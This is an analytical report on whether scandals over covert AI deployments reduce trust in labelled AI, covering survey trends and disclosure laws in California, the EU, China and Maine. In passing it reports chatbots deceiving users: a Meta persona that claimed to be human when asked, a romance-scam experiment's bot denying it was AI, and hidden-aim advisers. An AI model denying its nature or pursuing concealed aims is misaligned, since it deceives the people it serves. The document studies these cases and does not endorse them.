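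Operators of labelled AI are in the best position to collect better evidence from real cases. A bank with a labelled chatbot knows how many customers choose it each day and how many ask for a human instead. If a scandal is big news in one country and barely reported in another, a bank that operates in both could compare customers' choices in each country before and after the scandal. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since countries differ in other ways, but it would measure how people act towards a labelled system that had no part in the deception.

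## Public opinion before and after the scandals

No national survey series shows a sudden change in trust in AI when the covert deployments of 2025 came to light. The only sharp change came in 2023, when concern about AI rose in the United States, but the recent release of ChatGPT could easily explain this. A small effect of the 2025 revelations could still have gone undetected. Most of the surveys also measure attitudes to AI in general or to the companies behind it, so they are only an indirect guide to trust in labelled AI.

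### The trends

Pew Research Center asks American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series, ending with 3,488 interviews in June 2026. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. It reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

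Pew also asks how confident people are that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. In February 2026, 59% of 5,119 adults had little or no confidence, the same share as in August 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Gallup asks Americans, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (as quoted by its partner, Bentley University). Gallup found that the share answering "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share then fell to 27%.

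The main international comparison is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It compares attitudes in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, with those between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about them rose from 49% to 62%.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Exposed in between |
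|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (US) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Koko, CNET |
| More concerned than excited (US) | 52%, August 2023 | 51%, August 2024 | Sports Illustrated |
| More concerned than excited (US) | 51%, August 2024 | 50%, June 2025 | Reddit, Chicago Sun-Times |
| Little or no confidence in companies (US) | 59%, August 2024 | 59%, February 2026 | Reddit, Chicago Sun-Times |
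| Trust businesses on AI (US) | 31%, May 2025 | 27%, 2026 | Chicago Sun-Times |
| Willing to rely on AI (17 countries) | 52%, late 2022 | 43%, around the end of 2024 | Koko, CNET, Sports Illustrated |

Gallup happened to begin its 2025 survey of 3,007 people on 5 May, nine days after moderators told members of r/ChangeMyView about the secret AI accounts. It found more trust than in either earlier year. Pew asked about concern in mid-June, about three weeks after the Sun-Times printed its list of invented books, and found it one percentage point lower than the summer before. If both Pew surveys had a margin of error of about 1.6 points, as its February 2026 survey did, concern is unlikely to have risen by more than about 2 points.

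One measure of American opinion did get worse over those months. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. The share of Americans who expected generative AI to make society better had fallen by 6 points since a similar survey a year earlier, and the share who expected it to make society worse had risen by 7. The Reddit and Sun-Times cases may have contributed, but the question covers all of people's hopes and fears about the technology.

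A more specific question in the same survey, about how often journalists check AI output before publishing, fits the Sun-Times case better because the paper had printed AI output that nobody checked. The share of Americans who said always or often fell by 3 points, barely more than the 2 points that the Reuters Institute treats as noise. In Denmark, where publishers have promoted their responsible use of AI, the same share rose by 6 points.

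The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped 14 points in 2023, which is too much for the scandals alone to explain. Suppose one adult in ten had heard about Koko's or CNET's use of AI, which seems generous. Even if all of them had switched to being more concerned than excited, the share would have risen by only 10 points. Many people were also encountering generative AI for the first time. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33% between the same two surveys.

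The international decline is also hard to blame on those cases, which were American. Willingness to rely on AI fell furthest in Japan, from 43% to 21%, and the rise in worry was largest in Brazil and a few other countries outside the United States. The University of Melbourne and KPMG think the decline happened because people had used AI more and learned more about its limits, including its tendency to make things up.

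### How many people could have noticed

A scandal can change a national average only if enough people hear about it. The change is roughly the share of people who hear about it multiplied by the share of those who then change their answer. If 10% of adults had heard about the Reddit experiment and a fifth of them had become more concerned than excited, Pew's figure would have risen by 2 points. That is about the largest rise that could have gone unnoticed.

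The true figure may well be lower. Even if all 3.8 million members of the forum were American adults who read the announcement, they would make up about 1.4% of the country's adults. News coverage reached other people too, but no poll seems to have measured how many had heard of the experiment, or of any other covert deployment.

When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 1% named scams, fraud or impersonation. These answers suggest that most Americans don't have hidden AI in mind when they answer a general question about AI. Chatbots, the most common answer, are openly AI, which makes the general questions a little more useful as a guide to trust in disclosed AI. The answers don't show whether people knew about the scandals, since someone can remember the Reddit accounts and still think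 of ChatGPT first.

### What people say about hidden AI

Few people said they often suspect hidden AI in the news, though most said they do at least sometimes. In the Reuters Institute's six countries, about 15% of people said they always or often come across an unlabeled news story that they suspect AI helped to make. The figure was 17% in the United States, where interviewing started less than three weeks after the Sun-Times case.

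Other questions make the worry look much more widespread. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey across 47 countries, 70% of people agreed that they find it hard to trust online information because they don't know whether it is real or AI-generated, and 64% agreed that they were concerned about AI content or bots manipulating elections. But respondents were asked to agree or disagree with statements, and the first statement included a reason for the distrust. People tend to agree with statements like that, so the 70% is probably too high.

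Of the six countries, Argentina had the most people who suspected unlabelled AI in the news, with 30% suspecting it always or often. It was also the only one where people trusted ChatGPT at least as much as the news. In Britain only about 10% were that suspicious, yet more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it. The theory that people generalise from one AI to all AI wouldn't predict this pattern. Six countries are too few to establish a cause, and Argentines were more positive about AI on most questions. Still, people who suspect hidden AI can evidently trust a chatbot they know is AI.

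Surveys disagree on whether most Americans think they can spot AI content. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of 5,023 adults were not too confident or not at all confident that they could tell AI content from human work. Seven weeks later, Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reported that 57% were at least somewhat confident. The second survey let people answer "not sure", which, if anything, should have lowered that figure. The first survey showed the question on the same screen as one about how important it is to be able to tell, according to the questionnaire published by Pew Research Center (2025), and this may have made people think harder about whether they could.

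Demand for labels is strong however the question is worded. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of Americans consider it very or extremely important to be able to tell AI content from human work. In the 47-country study, 86% of people want news and social media companies to make AI content detectable. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 74% of 1,000 adults said campaigns should always disclose AI-written or AI-edited messages.

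But 45% in the same survey said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they learned that the campaign had used AI, so a campaign that discloses its AI use, as voters want, could lose some of their support. Toff and Simon found the same contradiction among news readers. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 62% find it unacceptable for businesses to use AI to create people or voices for advertisements, even when the businesses clearly say so.

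In *From political speeches to songs*, Pew Research Center also asked Americans how they would react to learning afterwards that AI had been used. 71% said they would like a political candidate less if they learned that AI had helped write a speech they enjoyed, and 56% said they would think less of a news article if they learned that AI had written it. Only 41% said they would feel worse about a customer service conversation if they learned they had been talking to a chatbot, while 53% said it would make no difference.

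These answers match real cases, in which people were angriest about AI where they had expected a person to be sincere or to take care. However, people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and the questions didn't describe anyone deliberately hiding the AI. They also covered only the speech, article or service in question, and nobody asked whether discovering one hidden chatbot would change how people felt about the next one that introduced itself as AI.

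### Using AI without trusting it

People use AI far more than their stated trust in it would suggest. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's app has reached a billion monthly users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Americans use chatbots, up from 33% who had ever used one in August 2024. Confidence in AI companies did not change between the two surveys.

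In the 47-country study, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Therefore, at least 20% of people, and at least 30% of regular users, used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

Trust still matters to how much people use AI. The correlation between the two was 0.48 in that study, so differences in trust account statistically for about 23% of the differences in use. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% told Pew that doubts about accuracy were a major reason, while more cited privacy (54%) or a lack of interest (60%). Fear of being misled on purpose was not among the five reasons Pew offered.

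Some use of AI requires no trust because people don't choose it. Employers introduce AI tools, and search engines put AI answers above their results. People can also use a system and check what it tells them. Some people who explained their views on AI search answers to the Reuters Institute said they treated the answers as a first pass and checked them elsewhere, especially on health and politics.

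A drop in trust measured by questionnaires after a scandal therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that people had stopped using labelled AI or were about to. Between 2022 and 2024, trust fell in most of the 17 countries, while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. A scandal could still do harm even if use held steady, because people might keep using a chatbot but believe less of what it told them. The most informative question would be whether people act on a chatbot's answers without checking them. Smith and colleagues asked this in their experiment, but the large national surveys generally don't include it.

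### Other reasons for opinion to change

Even a clear break in one of these series would be hard to attribute to an exposure, because fear of job losses is an obvious alternative explanation. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, Gallup found that trust in businesses on AI fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, but the fall in trust can be explained without a scandal.

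Political loyalties also affected opinion. Pew's overall figure stayed at 59%, but 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans now lack confidence in companies, whereas two years earlier there was no meaningful difference between the parties. Changes in opposite directions can therefore cancel out in the national average, and an effect of exposure in one group could go unnoticed.

Distrust has also been growing outside AI. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that trust in news fell in 29 of 48 countries and territories in 2026, to an average of 37%. Any decline in trust in AI-written news might partly reflect this wider decline. AI companies also faced a series of lawsuits in these years, and their products made well-publicised mistakes.

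Better products improved public opinion of AI. Gallup found that fewer Americans than in 2023 think AI is worse than a person at driving, financial advice or medical advice. This improvement in opinion could have hidden some damage from scandals.

International surveys show conflicting trends in public opinion of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* presents Ipsos polls in which people in many of 30 countries became more likely between 2022 and 2025 to say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell, in Brazil from 71% to 44%. Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI, which may bring to mind useful things people have bought, while the Melbourne and KPMG study asks about AI systems.

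### Surveys already in the field

A survey that is already running when a scandal breaks can avoid most of these problems. If it reaches a similar mix of people every day, those interviewed two days before the news and two days after should differ only by chance. Job fears and product quality don't change much in four days, so a sudden drop in trust would point to the scandal or to something else in the news that week.

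None of the large surveys above was under way when either of the 2025 stories broke. The 47-country study finished in January, Gallup ran its survey between the two stories, and Pew and the Reuters Institute started theirs in June.

*AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes at least one suitable survey. Every day, in more than 40 countries, the polling company Morning Consult asks whether people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing, and it covers dozens of brands. For a brand such as ChatGPT, this comes close to measuring trust in a system labelled as AI, which no general question about AI can do. The report compares April 2025 with April 2026. Most of the April 2025 interviews took place before the Reddit news came out on the 26th, but a year of other events also separates the two figures. The daily data from late April and May 2025 would be much more useful.

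The tracking could miss small effects because of its sample size. Morning Consult completes between 700 and 5,000 interviews a month per brand in each country. Comparing the month before a scandal with the month after would reveal a change of about 2 points with 5,000 interviews, but only a change of more than 5 points with 700. If few people had heard the news, the average might well change too little to detect.

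Surveying the same people before and after a scandal, and comparing them by how much they had heard about it, would help more than a bigger sample. Von Sikorski and colleagues did this with a political scandal. Pew and Gallup could do it with an AI scandal, because both have standing panels whose members answer surveys repeatedly. People who follow such news may differ from those who don't, but their earlier answers would show how much they differed beforehand. The British vape consultation made the national press in late October 2026, so researchers with recent panel answers from Britain could still make this comparison while people remember the story.

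## Disclosure laws and what they can do for trust

No study seems to have shown that making AI labels compulsory leads people to trust labelled AI more. In the clearest test so far, by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less, whether they did so voluntarily or because a rule required it. A law could still protect trust by reducing the number of covert deployments, which would leave fewer to expose. But most disclosure laws cover only whether people are told they are dealing with an AI, and they have led to few if any public cases.

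| Law | Who must disclose | In force since | Penalty | Hidden identity | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot to mislead people into a sale or sway a vote | July 2019 | None named in the law | In sales and elections | No |
| EU, Article 50 | Makers of AI that talks to people or generates content; users who publish deepfakes or some AI text | August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, unless the AI is obvious | No |
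| China, labelling measures | AI services, online platforms and people who post AI content | September 2025 | Left to other laws | Yes | No |
| Maine, Chatbot Disclosure Act | Businesses whose chatbots could pass for human | September 2025 | Under the state's unfair trade law | In dealings with consumers | No |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | January 2026 | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or actual losses | For companions | No |

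### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated. The bill makes it illegal to use a bot with the intent to mislead someone in California about its being a machine, if the user also means to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

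The Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView were not selling anything or campaigning in an election, so this law would probably not have covered them even if every member had lived in California. It would not have covered the fake net neutrality comments either, because a public consultation isn't an election. The law also exempts bots that are disclosed as AI, so it misses most cases where the bot's aim is hidden. A company selling a harmful adviser like the one in Smith and colleagues' experiment could have complied just by labelling it as AI.

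The law doesn't specify a penalty. Swartz (2019) notes that it also doesn't specify who can enforce it or whether people misled by a bot can sue. *I Am Robot* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, concludes that they can't sue, but that the state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under a separate unfair competition law.

An early draft of California's bot disclosure law required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly to those reports and send the attorney general regular figures, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018). The final version puts no duty on platforms. If the reporting rule had survived, researchers would now have about seven years of figures on covert bots to compare with surveys of trust.

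In 2025 California legislators tried to extend the law to any bot that could pass for human, whatever its purpose. Their bill, AB 410, required a bot to identify itself in its first message and to answer truthfully when asked what it was. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) illustrates the need for truthful answers with the magazine WIRED's test of Max, a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi. Max replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" when WIRED asked whether it was an AI, although a notice in the chat identified it as one.

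The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a Senate committee held it back that August. The bill might not have covered the Zurich accounts anyway, because it applied only to bots that communicate autonomously, not those with some human oversight, and the Zurich team said they had read every comment before posting it.

### Europe's transparency rules

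Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build AI systems to interact with people, whatever the purpose, to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, people must learn this by their first interaction at the latest. The rule covers AI companions but not systems that only recommend products or videos.

Companies whose systems generate text, sound or images must also mark the output in a form that software can read. Whoever publishes the material is mostly responsible for visible labels. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists deepfakes as needing these labels, along with AI-written text on matters of public interest if nobody has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

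These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that July gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out. That extension has now ended. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* lists the maximum fines. Companies can sign a voluntary code on marking and labelling, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that signing it doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

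Builders of interactive AI don't have to tell people it is AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a notice had no detectable effect on trust in roughly this situation. The duty still applies where people might expect a human, which is also where disclosure tends to reduce trust or sales.

The exemption for reviewed text could change what readers can infer from a label. CNET said that an editor had checked its AI articles, so they would probably not have needed a label under this rule. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human supervised the work. That assumption would usually be right for text that must carry a label under EU law, and some extra caution would be sensible. But a publisher that voluntarily labels carefully edited text may lose trust because readers assume that no one supervised it.

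Article 50 doesn't require anyone to disclose what a chatbot is trying to achieve. Article 5 of the same Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might well cover the adviser in Smith and colleagues' experiment if a company sold it. It probably wouldn't cover the chatbot that Velez and colleagues secretly instructed to argue about basic income, because the chatbot barely changed anyone's opinion and the harm would be hard to show. The same goes for most covert advertising.

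### China's labels

China's rules cover more of the steps between generating AI content and reading it. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require AI services to add visible labels to many kinds of content and to record its origin in the file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so.

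Chinese platforms must check the metadata of uploaded content and add a notice if it shows that AI made the content. If the metadata doesn't show this but the user declares that AI was used, the notice says the content may be AI-generated. If neither indicates AI but the platform detects signs of it, the notice says the content is suspected to be AI-generated. On a Chinese forum, anyone running accounts like the Zurich team's would have had to declare that AI wrote the comments, whatever their purpose, but not that the comments were meant to change people's minds.

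A service may still provide content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but it must first make the user's labelling duties clear and must keep a log for at least six months. The authorities can use the log to trace some covert material that the public can't recognise, though the public may never hear about it.

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that large companies made changes as the rules took effect. Zhipu AI's chatbot, for example, began displaying an AI notice and adding a disclaimer to copied text. This shows that a law can quickly put labels on major products, but not whether covert operators stopped hiding their AI or whether public trust in the newly labelled products changed.

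### Newer American laws

Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), another law firm's guide, describes narrower laws passed by several American states. Maine requires businesses to notify consumers that they are not dealing with a live human whenever a reasonable person couldn't tell, and consumers have a limited right to sue. A bank would have to give this notice if its chatbot could pass for an employee, but it wouldn't have to disclose that it had instructed the chatbot to steer customers towards expensive loans.

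California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which respond like humans and can meet people's social needs. Operators must remind users that they are talking to a chatbot, and must remind minors at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Repeated reminders may help someone absorbed in a long conversation, but no experiment on these reminders appears to have measured trust in other chatbots.

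Until 2025, Utah law required businesses to disclose a chatbot at the start of every conversation. They now have to do so only in "high-risk" conversations or when a consumer asks. Requiring disclosure when asked makes it illegal for a chatbot to deny being AI, as the one in the romance-scam experiment did, but doesn't help people who don't think to ask.

Free-speech law may also limit what disclosure American states can require. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that AB 410's duty to disclose all bots, not just malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) calls both points debatable, since courts often uphold disclosure requirements. But it accepts that some bots may follow a person's message so closely that the duty would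 affect that person's right to speak.

### Few cases to learn from

The Senate committee's 2025 analysis of AB 410 doesn't mention any cases brought under SB 1001, although the law had been in force for six years. Some businesses may have labelled their bots because of the law, and the attorney general may have settled complaints privately. But without public cases, nobody can tell from SB 1001 how exposing covert bots through legal action affects trust.

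American officials have mostly policed AI with older laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general use laws on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising. Laws against deceptive business practices could also cover hidden aims, because deception need not involve pretending to be human. The New York attorney general's investigation of the fake net neutrality comments concerned conduct in 2017, two years before California's bot law took effect.

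Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they accuse the company of deceiving the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe, not of hiding AI. Since everyone knows that ChatGPT is AI, the suits could directly lower trust in disclosed AI. Researchers would have to avoid attributing such a drop to covert deployment.

Enforcement may increase. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In Europe, Article 50 has applied for only four months, and no fine under it seems to have become public.

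### The case for a duty to disclose

One argument for compulsory disclosure is that operators who hide their AI keep the gains, while honest operators share the loss if the deception comes out. Suppose a firm earns an extra $100,000 a year by hiding that its sales agent is an AI. If the firm has a 10% chance of being exposed each year, and exposure would cost it $500,000 in business, its expected annual loss is $50,000, so hiding the AI is profitable.

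Now suppose that the exposure would also make customers warier of labelled AI, costing each of 200 honest firms $5,000. That adds $1 million to the damage, or $100,000 a year on average. The expected loss to all the firms together is $150,000, more than the gain from hiding the AI. But the firm that hides it bears only a third of that loss, so it has no financial reason to stop.

With these invented numbers, any fine above $500,000 would make hiding the AI unprofitable. At $2,500 per violation, California would have to prove just over 200 violations to exceed that amount. A regulator that rarely catches anyone would need far larger fines to have the same effect. If the chance of exposure were only 1%, the fine would have to exceed $9.5 million, or 3,800 violations in California. A busy sales bot could reach that number quickly if each deceived customer counted as one violation. The EU's maximum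 fine of €15 million would be enough in either case.

There is good evidence that hiding AI can be profitable, at least on sales calls like those in Luo and colleagues' study. A firm whose hidden use of AI causes a scandal doesn't normally compensate its competitors for the trust they lose as a result.

The weak point in this argument for a law is the $5,000 loss to each honest firm. The experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Manoli and colleagues suggest that distrust can spread to AI in general, but nobody has measured how much business, or even trust, a particular labelled system loses when someone else's covert AI is exposed. If customers instead see labelled systems as the honest alternative, the 200 firms would gain from the scandal and the argument would fail.

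The argument also assumes that a law would persuade enough firms to stop hiding their AI. Without counts of covert deployments before and after such laws, nobody knows whether it would. The example leaves out the cost of enforcing the law.

Lori Wilson, who wrote AB 410, argued for disclosure on the grounds that people have a right to know what they are interacting with online. That reason holds whether or not exposing one operator's covert AI lowers trust in other operators' labelled chatbots. Most experiments don't support the Assembly committee's further claim that "transparency fosters trust", since they find that an AI label lowers trust or leaves it unchanged. The committee's claim that disclosure prevents people from feeling deceived later has better support. Long and colleagues found that exposure damaged a health agency's reputation far more than labelling did.

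### Objections to compulsory labels

The people most determined to hide their AI are the least likely to obey a disclosure law. The Assembly committee accepts that "bad actors" probably wouldn't comply, but expects honest labels to teach the public that bots are common and make people more vigilant. The experiments on deepfake warnings suggest that this vigilance would also make people doubt genuine material. A better argument for disclosure laws is that they also apply to established organizations that hide AI. A bank or a newspaper has a reputation and money to lose, so it is much more likely than an anonymous scammer to obey.

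If deceptive operators do obey a disclosure law, fewer people are misled about whether they are talking to a machine, but the label becomes a weaker sign of honesty. In the invented example of 100 AI operators, 20 of them deceptive, 7.7% of labelled systems were deceptive at first. Suppose a new law leads all 80 honest operators to label their systems, along with 16 of the deceptive ones, who admit to using AI but hide its purpose. Then 16 of the 96 labelled systems, or 16.7%, are deceptive.

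The law could offset this by discouraging deception. If only 10 of the 100 operators remained deceptive and 8 of those used labels, 8 of the 98 labelled systems (8.2%) would be deceptive, nearly the same share as before the law. A rule that only requires labels is unlikely to achieve that, because an operator with a hidden aim can add the label and change nothing else.

Another objection is that compulsory labels punish honest operators. Schilke and Reimann's result on compulsory disclosure supports this. A universal rule would at least stop competitors from gaining an advantage by staying silent. In Jakesch and colleagues' first Airbnb study, labelled profiles lost no trust when every profile had a label. But customers can still compare AI work with human work under a disclosure law, and a business that uses AI may lose customers to one that employs people. If those customers knowingly prefer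 the human, they are making an informed choice, and the lost business is hardly a fault in the law.

Labels can also make people too confident in unlabelled material, which is known as the implied truth effect. Gaps in the law add to this risk. A European reader who has heard that AI articles must carry labels may assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article, when AI drafted it and an editor only reviewed it. Until 2 December 2026, a picture without a machine-readable mark could also have come from an older AI generator that didn't yet have to add one.

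### Marks and audits

Machine-readable marks would help because software can check them even when the person posting the material doesn't disclose that AI made it. According to Faegre Drinker, the European code calls for several layers of marking, which should make the marks harder to lose. Metadata alone is fragile, since a screenshot of a picture doesn't keep it. A covert operator can also modify an openly available model so that it adds no marks. Marks are therefore better at confirming where material came from than at proving that a human made unmarked material.

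China's rule on suspected AI deals with missing marks, but it risks labelling human work as AI. Suppose that 2,500 of 100,000 unmarked posts come from AI, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of human posts. It would flag 2,000 AI posts and 1,950 human ones, so almost half of the notices would be wrong. (These numbers are invented, but AI's share of the posts matches the estimate for Reddit.)

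Audits could do more than labels to reveal hidden aims, because an inspector could ask for a chatbot's instructions, which its users can't see. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows that the 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office demand information and conduct remote or on-site inspections. The office's authority covers systems whose developer also built the underlying AI model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities instead oversee many small companies that adapt someone else's model.

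Good audits would also uncover more wrongdoing, at least at first, and each case could lower trust in AI generally. People might react differently to a deception caught by a regulator than to one found by a journalist, because the first shows that somebody is checking. No experiment seems to have compared the two. Researchers could show everyone the same labelled chatbot, tell some participants that a regulator inspects it, and then tell a random half of each group about a rival's covert AI. If the scandal reduced trust less among those who knew about the inspections, that would be evidence that legal backing protects trust in labelled AI.
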